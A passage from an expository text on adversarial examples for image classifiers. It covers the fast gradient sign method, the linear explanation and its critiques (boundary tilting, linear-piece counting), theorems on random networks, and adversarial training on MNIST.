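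The photograph classifier's first guess was right only 3.0 percent of the time, and Karpathy conceded that fooling it was less impressive than fooling a leading network. A model this inaccurate probably scores the winning class only slightly above the others for most photographs. The experiment shows that tiny changes can make a classifier with no hidden layers confidently mislabel photographs, but it can't show that deep networks fail for the same reason.

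Karpathy also varied the regularization. Strong regularization gave smooth weights and an accuracy of 1.6 percent, and the altered photographs looked noticeably different from the originals. With very weak regularization, the accuracy was 2.8 percent, and the model assigned 100 percent confidence to the wrong class for altered photographs practically indistinguishable from the originals. He suggested that smaller weights force the attacker to make larger changes. As with weight decay on MNIST, smaller weights cannot fully explain the difference, and their smoother pattern must also have mattered.

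### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its loss has a gradient with respect to the image. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss J as if it were linear near the image x:

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g·r, where g is the gradient of J at x

This has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of w. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises the approximate loss the most is

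r = ε sign(g)

They named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation. Unlike the L-BFGS search, it fixes the size of the change in advance and makes the correct label as unlikely as it can, without choosing which label replaces it.

The three-pixel classifier from the beginning shows how good the approximation is. Its image was (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), with a loss of 0.13 and a gradient of (0.24, −0.36, −0.12). With ε = 0.1, the method gives r = (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and predicts that the loss will rise by 0.07. The actual rise is 0.09, because the loss curves upward. This error doesn't affect the choice of r, since the gap between the two scores is exactly linear and the gradient has the same signs everywhere. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation with the same max norm raises the loss more. With more classes or hidden layers, the signs can change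 between the original image and the perturbed one, so the method is only approximate.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest. Maxout networks were among the best of their time, misclassifying only 0.94 percent of ordinary MNIST digits. Under the attack, the maxout network misclassified slightly fewer digits than softmax regression did, but it assigned much higher confidence to its wrong answers.

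These are large perturbations. An ε of 0.25 changes every pixel by 64 grey levels and gives an L2 norm of up to 7, about four times what the L-BFGS search needed against networks with two hidden layers. Goodfellow showed in his 2016 slides that a change with an L2 norm of 3.96 is enough to turn one digit into another. But the attack spreads its change evenly, and the different digits he compared are at least 0.76 apart in max norm, so by that measure an altered digit stays closer to its original than to his examples of other digits. The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to picture because the team preprocessed those images to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation and not a number of grey levels.

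The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the team altered with ε = 0.007 to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network that Szegedy had helped design. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture, reports that the network labeled it "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after it.

Goodfellow writes in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the team changed the network's 32-bit inputs by so little that the 8-bit version of the panda picture stays the same. The 0.007 presumably refers to the wider range of input values that GoogLeNet uses, because on a scale from 0 to 1 it would be nearly two grey levels. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also notes that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the perturbation. The panda therefore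 illustrates the argument about precision very clearly, but it is a poor example of an attack, because anyone who had to submit an ordinary image file would lose the change on saving it.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needed so little computation as evidence for their explanation, and added that rotating the image vector slightly towards the gradient also worked reliably. These results give the explanation some support, because in a wildly irregular function the gradient at one image would be useless a short distance away, and here it remained useful over a long step. But the method only needs the loss to be high at the end of the step, whether or not it rose linearly along the way.

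*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) later supported a narrower claim by proving that a single gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained, so overfitting cannot explain their weakness. Trained networks could still have further weaknesses.

The way people build networks also gave a reason to expect near-linear behaviour. Rectified linear units, which replace negative sums with zero, are linear on each side of zero. Maxout units, which output the largest of several sums, are linear as long as the same sum stays largest. Designers chose these functions to make training easier, and they tune S-shaped sigmoid units to stay on the steep, almost straight part of the curve for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the near-linearity that makes models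 easy to optimize also makes them easy to perturb.

### Tracing a straight line through an image

If the linear explanation is right, errors should continue along the attack direction instead of ending after a short distance. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues took an MNIST image of a 4, computed the sign pattern of its gradient once, and added multiples of that pattern to the image, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They plotted the maxout network's ten class scores at each step.

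Plotted against ε, the scores formed long, nearly straight lines. The 4 had the highest score only on a short stretch around the original image. Further out, a wrong digit scored highest over a wide range of ε, and the 4 did not regain the lead. The scores became more extreme with distance, so the network was most confident about images that no longer looked like digits. Goodfellow later published a similar plot for a photograph of a car.

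The straight segments near the image were long, and the errors formed one continuous stretch. Both findings count heavily against the idea that errors lie in tiny pockets among correctly classified images, but they come from only a few lines, all of which follow the gradient. The straightness alone proves little, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by design. Its scores along any line consist of finitely many straight segments, so they must become exactly linear far enough out.

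The linear explanation also predicts that many other directions work. Any direction with a positive component along the gradient will raise the approximate loss if the step is long enough. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) calculates how many such directions can be mutually perpendicular. If a direction is good enough whenever it has at least a share α of the gradient's full effect, there can be up to 1/α² of them, because the squared shares of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. For example, if α = 1/5, there can be up to 25 such directions.

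They built such sets of directions for each test digit, allowing perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 5. For a fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image, about 25 of which also caused errors in a deeper network. Random mixtures of these directions with an L2 norm of 5 caused errors 99 percent of the time in the first network and 89 percent in the second. The regions of error are therefore broad, though 44 directions out of 784 are still a small part of the space and an L2 norm of 5 is a large perturbation. For convolutional networks, they found only 15 directions, 2 of which also caused errors in a second network.

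The linear explanation soon became standard. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues against it but calls it "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions.

### Why different networks agree on the wrong label

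Broad regions of error make two models more likely to misclassify the same image, but they do not explain why the models would choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained with the methods of the time all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different parts of the training set because learning generalizes. If so, an attack on one network would push the image towards the same wrong class for all of them.

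They tested this by making adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network compares the image with a stored template for each class and responds only when the two are close. If shared linear behaviour causes the agreement, softmax regression should repeat the maxout network's mistakes more often than the RBF network does.

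| Second model | Same wrong label, out of all maxout errors | Same wrong label, where both models erred |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The middle column depends both on how often the other model errs and on how often its errors match the maxout network's. Dividing it by the last column gives the share of the maxout network's errors on which the other model also erred, about 65 percent for softmax regression and 29 percent for the RBF network. The last column measures only how often the errors match, and softmax regression matches the maxout network clearly more often than the RBF network does, as predicted.

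The 54.3 percent is harder to interpret. Two models choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree 11 percent of the time, but the baseline should be higher because some digits look alike and networks predict some classes more often than others. When given pure noise, one maxout network labelled 45.3 percent of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. The team did not control for such shared tendencies. They noted that the RBF network also matched softmax regression's class 53.6 percent of the time and inferred that the RBF network had a strong linear component too. But if high agreement supports the linear explanation even when it comes from the model chosen for being nonlinear, the test is rather hard to fail. The team concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the common mistakes, but not all of them.

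Later measurements support the idea of similar boundaries more than the idea of a common linear classifier. Tramèr and colleagues compared logistic regression, a support vector machine (another linear classifier) and a neural network on MNIST. For most pairs, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the test image. In one measurement along the attack direction, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and a second network's boundary only 0.32 from the first, so an attack that overshoots by a fifth will usually fool both. But the boundaries were also closer to each other than to the image along directions unrelated to an attack. Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not carry over between linear and quadratic models, even though both were vulnerable.

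*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular for most photographs. This fits badly with the claim that all the networks resemble one linear classifier. The gradients could still share a component, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.003, so even a small cosine can be much larger than chance would typically produce.

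### A generative model, an ensemble and RBF networks

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested other ideas about what ordinary networks lacked. One was that a classifier learns only what separates the classes, while a generative model learns what the images themselves are like and so would distinguish altered images from real ones. To test this, they chose the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine because it classifies digits without a separate classifier on top and its gradients are easy to compute. It misclassified 0.88 percent of ordinary digits and 97.5 percent of adversarial ones at ε = 0.25.

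This shows that generative training is not enough by itself, but it covers only one model, and Goodfellow and colleagues allowed that another form of generative training might help. In their closing list of findings, they state without these caveats that models of the input distribution are not resistant. Goodfellow later gave a more general reason for doubt. Two generative models can assign nearly the same probability to every image and still disagree completely about the classes, so training only for a good fit to the images does little to favor the model with the right classes.

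Some generative classifiers have since done much better. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to estimate how likely an image is under each class. The method guaranteed a correct label for over 70 percent of CIFAR-10 images against any change with an L2 norm below 0.5. That is a distortion of about 2 grey levels, so the test is much milder than ε = 0.25 on MNIST, but the guarantee covers every attack of that size. Generative classifiers have not become the usual solution. The competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on training with adversarial examples, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

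Another possible explanation was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging over many networks would cancel out. The team trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights, the order of the training images and the units temporarily switched off during training. Adversarial examples made for the whole ensemble at ε = 0.25 fooled it 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 percent for a single network. Examples made for one member still fooled the ensemble 87.9 percent of the time.

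The second figure provides the comparison missing in 2013, between networks that differ only in their random seeds. Eleven of the twelve networks were not used to make those examples, yet averaging in their votes barely reduced the errors. The errors therefore don't depend on the chance details of one training run, at least for perturbations this large. But the twelve networks shared a design and a training set, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles of dissimilar models.

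The team used RBF networks as its example of a nonlinear model. For an image x and a class with template μ, the network computes the probability exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)), where the matrix β must make the exponent negative everywhere except at μ. This probability falls towards zero as the image moves away from μ in any direction, whereas a linear score keeps growing as the image moves in the direction of the weights.

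At ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4 percent of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence on the mistakes was only 1.2 percent, against 60.6 percent on ordinary test digits. (The RBF outputs evidently did not have to add up to 1, since a softmax over ten digits always gives its top label at least 10 percent.) The team also tested the models on 10,000 samples of random noise with a standard deviation of 1, counting an error whenever a model gave any digit more than 50 percent confidence. The maxout network failed on 98.35 percent of the samples, softmax regression on 59.8 percent and the RBF network on none. About half of the numbers in each sample are negative, or darker than black, so these inputs are far outside anything a camera could produce.

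These results support the claim that linear behaviour makes networks overconfident far from their training data. They do not show that removing this behaviour would eliminate adversarial examples, because the RBF network still gave the wrong label more than half the time. Goodfellow and colleagues call the network "naturally immune" only in the sense that it has low confidence when it is fooled. A program could refuse to label images when its confidence is low, but Goodfellow considers this unsatisfying, since a spammer, for instance, would still gain from messages the filter declined to classify.

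RBF networks also generalize poorly, because an image that has shifted slightly no longer matches its template. The team tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of unit by building deeper networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training set.

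## Later tests of the linear explanation

The linear explanation adds up the effects of many tiny pixel changes on a score, but the total means little unless it is compared with the size of the score. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this their first criticism of the explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

### Does the number of pixels matter?

The score w·x is a sum over all n pixels, and so is the attacker's change to it, w·r. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that if weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as images get larger, both sums grow in proportion to n. Their ratio stays constant, so a larger image gives the attacker no advantage.

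They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the training examples of both classes. They trained one SVM on the original 28 by 28 images and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation. Both sets contained a little added noise, and both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7 percent. Fooling them on 99 percent of the test digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these norms give distortions of 0.164 and 0.155, or about 42 and 40 grey levels, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

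Enlarging a digit is a special case, however. For a linear classifier without an offset, the distance from an image to the boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. Enlarging the digits stretches the pattern of weights along with them, so θ hardly changes. If the weights have nothing to do with the image, positive and negative terms in w·x mostly cancel. The score then grows only as √n, while the effect of the attack still grows as n. In that case |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n, which is 1/28 for an MNIST digit and 1/388 for an ImageNet photograph. Extra pixels therefore help an attacker when they affect the weights without adding much to the score. Tanay and Griffin refuted the general claim that more dimensions make the problem worse, but in some problems they do.

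### A linear classifier that resists small changes

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem with 10,000 dimensions in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly. It ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

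Tanay and Griffin admitted that their problem was very artificial. Their counterexample does not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who had claimed only that a linear model "can" have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. But it does show that linearity and high dimension are not enough to determine whether small changes will fool a classifier, because the arrangement of the classes matters too. On the single-line images that Fawzi and colleagues constructed, a linear classifier was both perfectly accurate and easy to fool. Tanay and Griffin's complaint that the linear explanation offers no way to tell in advance whether a problem will be like this seems fair.

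### Digits and photographs

Tanay and Griffin also objected that linear classifiers on MNIST fail in a different way from deep networks on ImageNet. The changes to the digits are easy to see, and Tanay and Griffin thought they were also easy to interpret. The weights that separate 3s from 7s look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, although Goodfellow and colleagues had considered the pattern hard to recognize. The change that made GoogLeNet mistake a panda for a gibbon is invisible in the image and, viewed on its own, looks like fine-grained noise. Tanay and Griffin argued that it is unsurprising that a visible change towards another class fools a simple model, and that this does not help explain the failures of deep networks.

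This comparison is flawed because it changes the images as well as the model. In the 2013 experiments on MNIST, the changes needed to fool networks with two hidden layers were about as large as those needed to fool the weakly penalized linear classifier, so depth had not made the changes harder to see. Karpathy's linear classifier for photographs failed after practically invisible changes, though it was too inaccurate to be strong evidence. The visibility of the changes seems to depend more on the images than on whether the model is linear.

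The difference between perturbations that form a meaningful pattern and those that look like noise is harder to dismiss. Tanay and Griffin then produced both kinds with linear classifiers.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Their alternative explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images. This can be pictured as a horizontal line on a sheet of paper. Dots for one class lie on the line, 1 to 2 centimetres to the right of its centre, and dots for the other class lie at the same distances to the left. A vertical boundary through the centre separates the classes, and a dot 1.5 centimetres from the centre has to move that far to cross it.

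If the boundary is rotated around the centre by an angle θ until it is almost horizontal, it still separates the classes, because all the dots lie on one horizontal line. But the dot at 1.5 centimetres is now only 1.5 cos θ centimetres from the boundary, which is 0.23 centimetres at 81 degrees and 0.03 at 89 degrees. The shortest path from the dot to the boundary runs almost straight up or down, a direction in which the data never vary. Test accuracy cannot reveal the problem, because the test dots lie on the same line.

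Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. It is also approximately possible when the data vary a little in the tilting direction. In one of their examples, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance along the line, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2 percent of the points.

They measured the strength of adversarial examples by comparing a boundary with that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the class whose average image is closest. Let i and j be the average images of the two classes, and let m(i) be the mirror image of i on the other side of the boundary. The strength is

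s = arctan(‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖)

This is zero if one average is the mirror image of the other, and it approaches 90 degrees as the boundary nears i. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, s is the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier.

For the SVM on 3s and 7s, this angle was 4 degrees with the strongest regularization and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between. With weak regularization, training error approached zero, test error rose and the weights started to look like noise. The changes that fooled these overfitted classifiers were barely visible and fine-grained, much like the one that fooled GoogLeNet. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, also caused by overfitting.

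Tilting itself is convincing, but some evidence, including results from their own experiments, counts against overfitting as its general cause. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the angle rose to 86 degrees, and an attacker could change the label by altering pixels outside the digit. Yet the test error fell slightly, to 1.2 percent, whereas overfitting would be expected to raise it. Some adversarial digits made for one network also fooled another network trained on a separate half of the data, which is further evidence against overfitting.

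A tilted boundary can be perfectly flat, so tilting is compatible with the linear explanation and adds a reason why the boundary might be close to the data.

### Counting the linear pieces

The output of a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) changes at a constant rate along a straight line through the input space until a unit switches on or off, which starts a new linear piece. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* introduced an algorithm that finds every switching point on the line between two images. A unit switches where its input crosses zero, so a unit whose input rises steadily from −1 to 3 switches a quarter of the way along the line. The algorithm finds every crossing in the first layer, then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece.

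Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to lines between an image and its fast-gradient-sign version. They reasoned that if the linear explanation is right, both images should lie in the same piece, but the lines crossed many pieces. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, lines in the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as lines in a random direction, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the explanation's fundamental assumption.

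Sotoudeh and Thakur had disproved only the strictest form of the linear explanation, because a line made of many short pieces can still be almost straight. They recognized this and in a second test compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the way. The two differed by more than 250 percent on average. This is a more serious objection, because it suggests that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the function a short distance away.

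Even so, the comparison used the whole gradient, and only the part that lies along the attack direction affects the outcome. The total change in the loss is

J(x + r) − J(x) = ∫₀¹ g(x + tr)·r dt

where g is the gradient at each point on the way. Suppose that g has length 1 at the original image and points along r. If it then gains a component of length 2.5 at right angles to r, it has changed by 250 percent, but the loss keeps rising at exactly the same rate. An image has hundreds or thousands of directions at right angles to r, so there is plenty of room for such changes. A measurement of the slope along r alone would be a better test. The line plots by Goodfellow and colleagues showed nearly straight scores in that direction, but only for a few images.

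Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so they were more linear. This can still fit the claim that excessive linearity makes networks easy to fool, because the slope matters as well. If a score is linear but changes very gently, an attacker has to change the image a lot to change the label.

### Theorems about random networks

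Several theorems concern untrained networks with random weights. The network outputs one number, and its sign is the label. The cosine calculation above shows that an input x with d values typically lies about ‖x‖/√d from the boundary of a random linear classifier. The theorems show that deeper, nonlinear networks are often just as easy to fool.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for fully connected ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. If an attacker follows the gradient continuously, a path of length about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, changes the sign with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. The proof scales the input to length √d and has three steps:

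1. The output is probably no larger than about √(log d).
2. A short move switches off only a few of the clearly active units in each layer, so the gradient stays longer than some fixed constant throughout the neighbourhood.
3. The output therefore changes at a guaranteed rate along the path and soon passes zero.

The gradient may change direction along this path, so the proof does not require the network to be nearly linear.

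Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, did prove near-linearity, for networks with one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x))

Each a is +1 or −1 at random, the entries of each w are Gaussian with variance 1/d, and ψ is the activation function. For an input of length √d, the typical sizes of the output and its gradient do not depend on d. If ψ is smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. The function is therefore almost linear over any distance much shorter than √d, and a single gradient step of roughly constant length, about 1/√d of the input's length, is enough to change the output's sign. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as "a theoretical confirmation" of the hypothesis that Goodfellow and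 colleagues proposed.

The number of hidden units must grow more slowly than an exponential function of d. For ReLUs, the upper limit is stricter, and the number must also exceed d by a factor of about log² d. If the unspecified constants are close to 1, no number of hidden units satisfies both ReLU conditions for an image with 784 pixels. The conditions are probably much stricter than necessary. In simulations of random networks with one hidden layer, a single step changed the sign for every sample once d and k were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

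The ReLU case also shows why counting linear pieces is a poor test of linearity. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units, and an input with 784 values and length 28 is moved a distance of 1 in a random direction. Each unit has about a 1.1 percent chance of switching on or off, so the step crosses more than 100 pieces. Each switch adds a small vector to the gradient or removes one, but these vectors have random signs and largely cancel, so the gradient changes by only about 15 percent over the step.

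Later theorems relaxed the requirement that each layer be narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) required only that no layer be exponentially wider than another, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* removed the restriction on width.

Daniely (2025) later proved, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, that close adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth and in a wider class of networks with odd activation functions, for which ψ(−z) = −ψ(z). With odd functions, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so positive and negative outputs are equally common among all rotated versions of an input. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point is close to the edge of any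 region that fills half of it. Because the weights are random, the original input is no more likely than any other rotated version to be an exception.

This proof does not use linearity, so adversarial examples in random networks are not by themselves evidence for the linear explanation. The near-linearity that Bubeck and colleagues proved matters mainly because it makes the examples easy to find, whereas Daniely's proof gives no method for finding them. His bound is also of no practical use for colour photographs, because d is the number of channels, meaning the number of values at each position in the image, and a colour photograph has only three.

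Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained the shorter distance and a method as well.

| Theorem | Random networks covered | Main restrictions | Distance, ignoring constants and logarithms | How to find the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; each layer much narrower than the last | ‖x‖ / √(input values) | Following the gradient continuously |
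| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Width less than exponential; ReLU layers wider than the input | ‖x‖ / √(input values) | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU or odd activation | Fixed depth for ReLU | ‖x‖ / √(channels) or less | No method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation | Fixed depth; channels cannot increase much between layers | ‖x‖ / √(input values) | One gradient step |

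The 2026 theorem still does not cover ordinary image classifiers. It excludes standard ReLUs, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for them. Its limit on channels also rules out designs such as AlexNet, whose first layer turns 3 channels into 96.

### From random weights to trained ones

Daniely and Schacham conclude from their theorem that one should expect adversarial examples unless something restricts the weights or the inputs. Training restricts the weights, and this can put the boundary much farther from the images. In the problem with black and white half-images, an image from the white class has a length of about 82. The boundary of a random linear classifier would typically be about 1 percent of that length from the image, while the trained SVM's boundary was 35 away, or 43 percent.

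Training moved the boundary much less in the networks of 2013. If the root-mean-square pixel value is taken as about 0.33 for MNIST digits and 0.5 for photographs, the average perturbation was 17 percent of the image's length for the digit network with 100 units per layer and 1.3 percent for AlexNet. Both figures are about five times 1/√n, the typical distance for a random linear classifier. The two networks differ in so many ways that the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the number of dimensions accounts for much of the difference between digits and photographs. Daniely and Schacham found distances of a similar order in a small experiment. They scaled MNIST digits to a length of 28 and trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd digits from even ones. Most of the 1,000 digits they attacked needed a change of only a few units, compared with the distance of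 1 that 1/√n would give.

Daniely cites two papers, by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, that prove adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks.

Trained networks can also be vulnerable without being nearly linear. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained on one-step adversarial examples become fairly resistant to one-step attacks but still fail against attacks that take several steps and recompute the gradient at each step. If such a network were nearly linear around each image, one step in the best direction would work about as well as several.

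For ordinary networks, the linear approximation remains useful. If a score f is the gap between the correct class and a wrong one, and f is nearly linear around an image, the distance to the boundary between them is approximately

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

and a single gradient step can cover it. This explains why cheap attacks work so well. But the formula gives a short distance only if the gap is small compared with the gradient, and linearity does not determine either quantity. Boundary tilting describes one way for the gradient to become large without any loss of accuracy. Why training on natural images produces such boundaries is a separate question, and later researchers looked for the answer in the features that networks learn.

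## Training on adversarial images to reduce ordinary errors

Szegedy and colleagues proposed training networks on adversarial examples before anyone had a good explanation for them. They hoped this training would make a network more accurate on ordinary digits, and they judged the result by the error rate on the normal test set.

Much of this early work put less weight on resisting attacks than on reducing ordinary errors. One reason, given by Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, was that adversarial images hardly ever arise by accident. When Lyu and colleagues added noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to MNIST digits, the error rates of three linear classifiers rose by at most 0.07 percentage points. They concluded that warnings about the danger of adversarial images were somewhat too cautious, but their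 argument holds only if nobody alters an image on purpose.

Adversarial images almost never occur naturally, so it is less clear why training on them should reduce errors on ordinary images. Programmers usually enlarge a training set with the kinds of altered images they expect in the test set, such as slightly shifted ones. In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) offered an explanation he called speculative. A decision boundary can pass very close to a training image without raising the loss on it, and a new image of the same kind may then land on the wrong side. Training on the adversarial version pushes the boundary away in the direction where it is closest. The next time the image is used in training, the boundary may be closest in another direction, so the margin gradually widens wherever it was too small.

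### A pool of examples for each layer

The method of 2013 also altered the numbers inside the network. If h is the output of some layer, an adversarial example for that layer is a vector h + r that the layers above it misclassify. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of such examples for each layer and alternated between updating the pools and training the network:

1. Generate new adversarial examples for the current network and use them to replace a random part of each pool.
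2. Mix the pooled examples with the original training set.
3. Train the network on the mixture, using the examples for each layer to train all the layers above it.
4. Repeat, so that the pools keep up with the changing network.

A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each reached an error rate below 1.2 percent on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. A network of this size had an error rate of 1.6 percent with weight decay alone and about 1.3 percent with careful use of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them.

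Szegedy and colleagues called the experiment preliminary. They did not report the number of runs, the size of the pools or the size of the changes, and misclassifying about ten fewer digits than dropout is weak evidence without repeated runs. They saw the gain only when they generated examples for the layer outputs, and examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input or the lower layers. They planned a systematic comparison.

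L-BFGS required so much computation that further experiments were difficult. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this was partly why nobody had shown that training on adversarial images could improve on dropout's results on a leading benchmark.

### The adversarial objective

The fast gradient sign method made training cheaper because it needs only one gradient computation per image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss J(x) with

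αJ(x) + (1 − α)J(x + ε sign(g))

where g is the gradient of J at x. They set α to 0.5, which gives the original and altered images equal weight, and never tried another value because their first guess worked well enough. The program makes new altered images at every step, so there is no need for a pool. Nøkland, who trained on the altered images alone, measured an increase of roughly 70 percent in the time for each pass through the data.

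For logistic regression, the adversarial part of this objective has an exact formula. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and let w·x + b be the score, with positive scores meaning +1. The ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + e^z). The formula then follows in three steps:

1. The loss rises as y(w·x + b) falls, so the attacker tries to make this product as small as possible.
2. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best perturbation is r = −εy sign(w).
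3. Since w·sign(w) is the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, the product falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁.

The adversarial loss is therefore

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Goodfellow and colleagues print a version in which y multiplies the whole expression in brackets. This version is correct for y = +1 but would reward large weights for y = −1.

This looks like L1 regularization, a form of weight decay that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the term is inside ζ, so its effect depends on how well the classifier is doing on the image. The two-pixel classifier from earlier, with weights (3, 4), has ‖w‖₁ = 7. It labels the image (0.6, 0.7) "light" with 97 percent confidence. With ε = 0.1, the attack raises the loss by 0.027 if that label is correct and by 0.69 if the correct label is "dark". An L1 penalty with the same coefficient adds 0.7 in both cases.

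Adversarial training therefore stops penalizing the weights once the classifier is right by a wide margin, while the L1 penalty continues. When a model is too simple to fit its training data, few images reach that margin, and adversarial training makes the fit even worse. With more than two classes, L1 regularization overstates the damage an attacker can do even further, because it assumes that a single perturbation can exploit every class's weights at once, which is usually impossible.

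Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the first layer's weights, using maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error above 5 percent. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the penalty adds up the weights of every unit in the layer. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its accuracy on new digits.

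### Sixteen digits out of 10,000

The first maxout network had 240 units per layer and already used dropout. Adversarial training reduced its test error from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, or ten fewer misclassified digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer and changed the rule for ending training. The error on ordinary validation digits had become almost flat, so they chose the length of training using the error on adversarial validation digits, which was still changing. They then trained again on all 60,000 digits.

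Four of the five runs had an error rate of 0.77 percent and the fifth had 0.83 percent, for an average of 0.782 percent. That is about 16 fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits than at the original rate of 0.94 percent. If the two networks had been tested on separate samples of that size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 errors. They were tested on the same digits, so the uncertainty is probably smaller.

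The fairer comparison is with the larger network trained in the ordinary way, which overfitted and had an error rate of 1.14 percent. The adversarially trained network made 36 fewer errors, although the new stopping rule may have contributed. Goodfellow and colleagues called its 0.782 percent error rate the best result reported for MNIST by methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, but they considered it statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79 percent of a deep Boltzmann machine trained with dropout.

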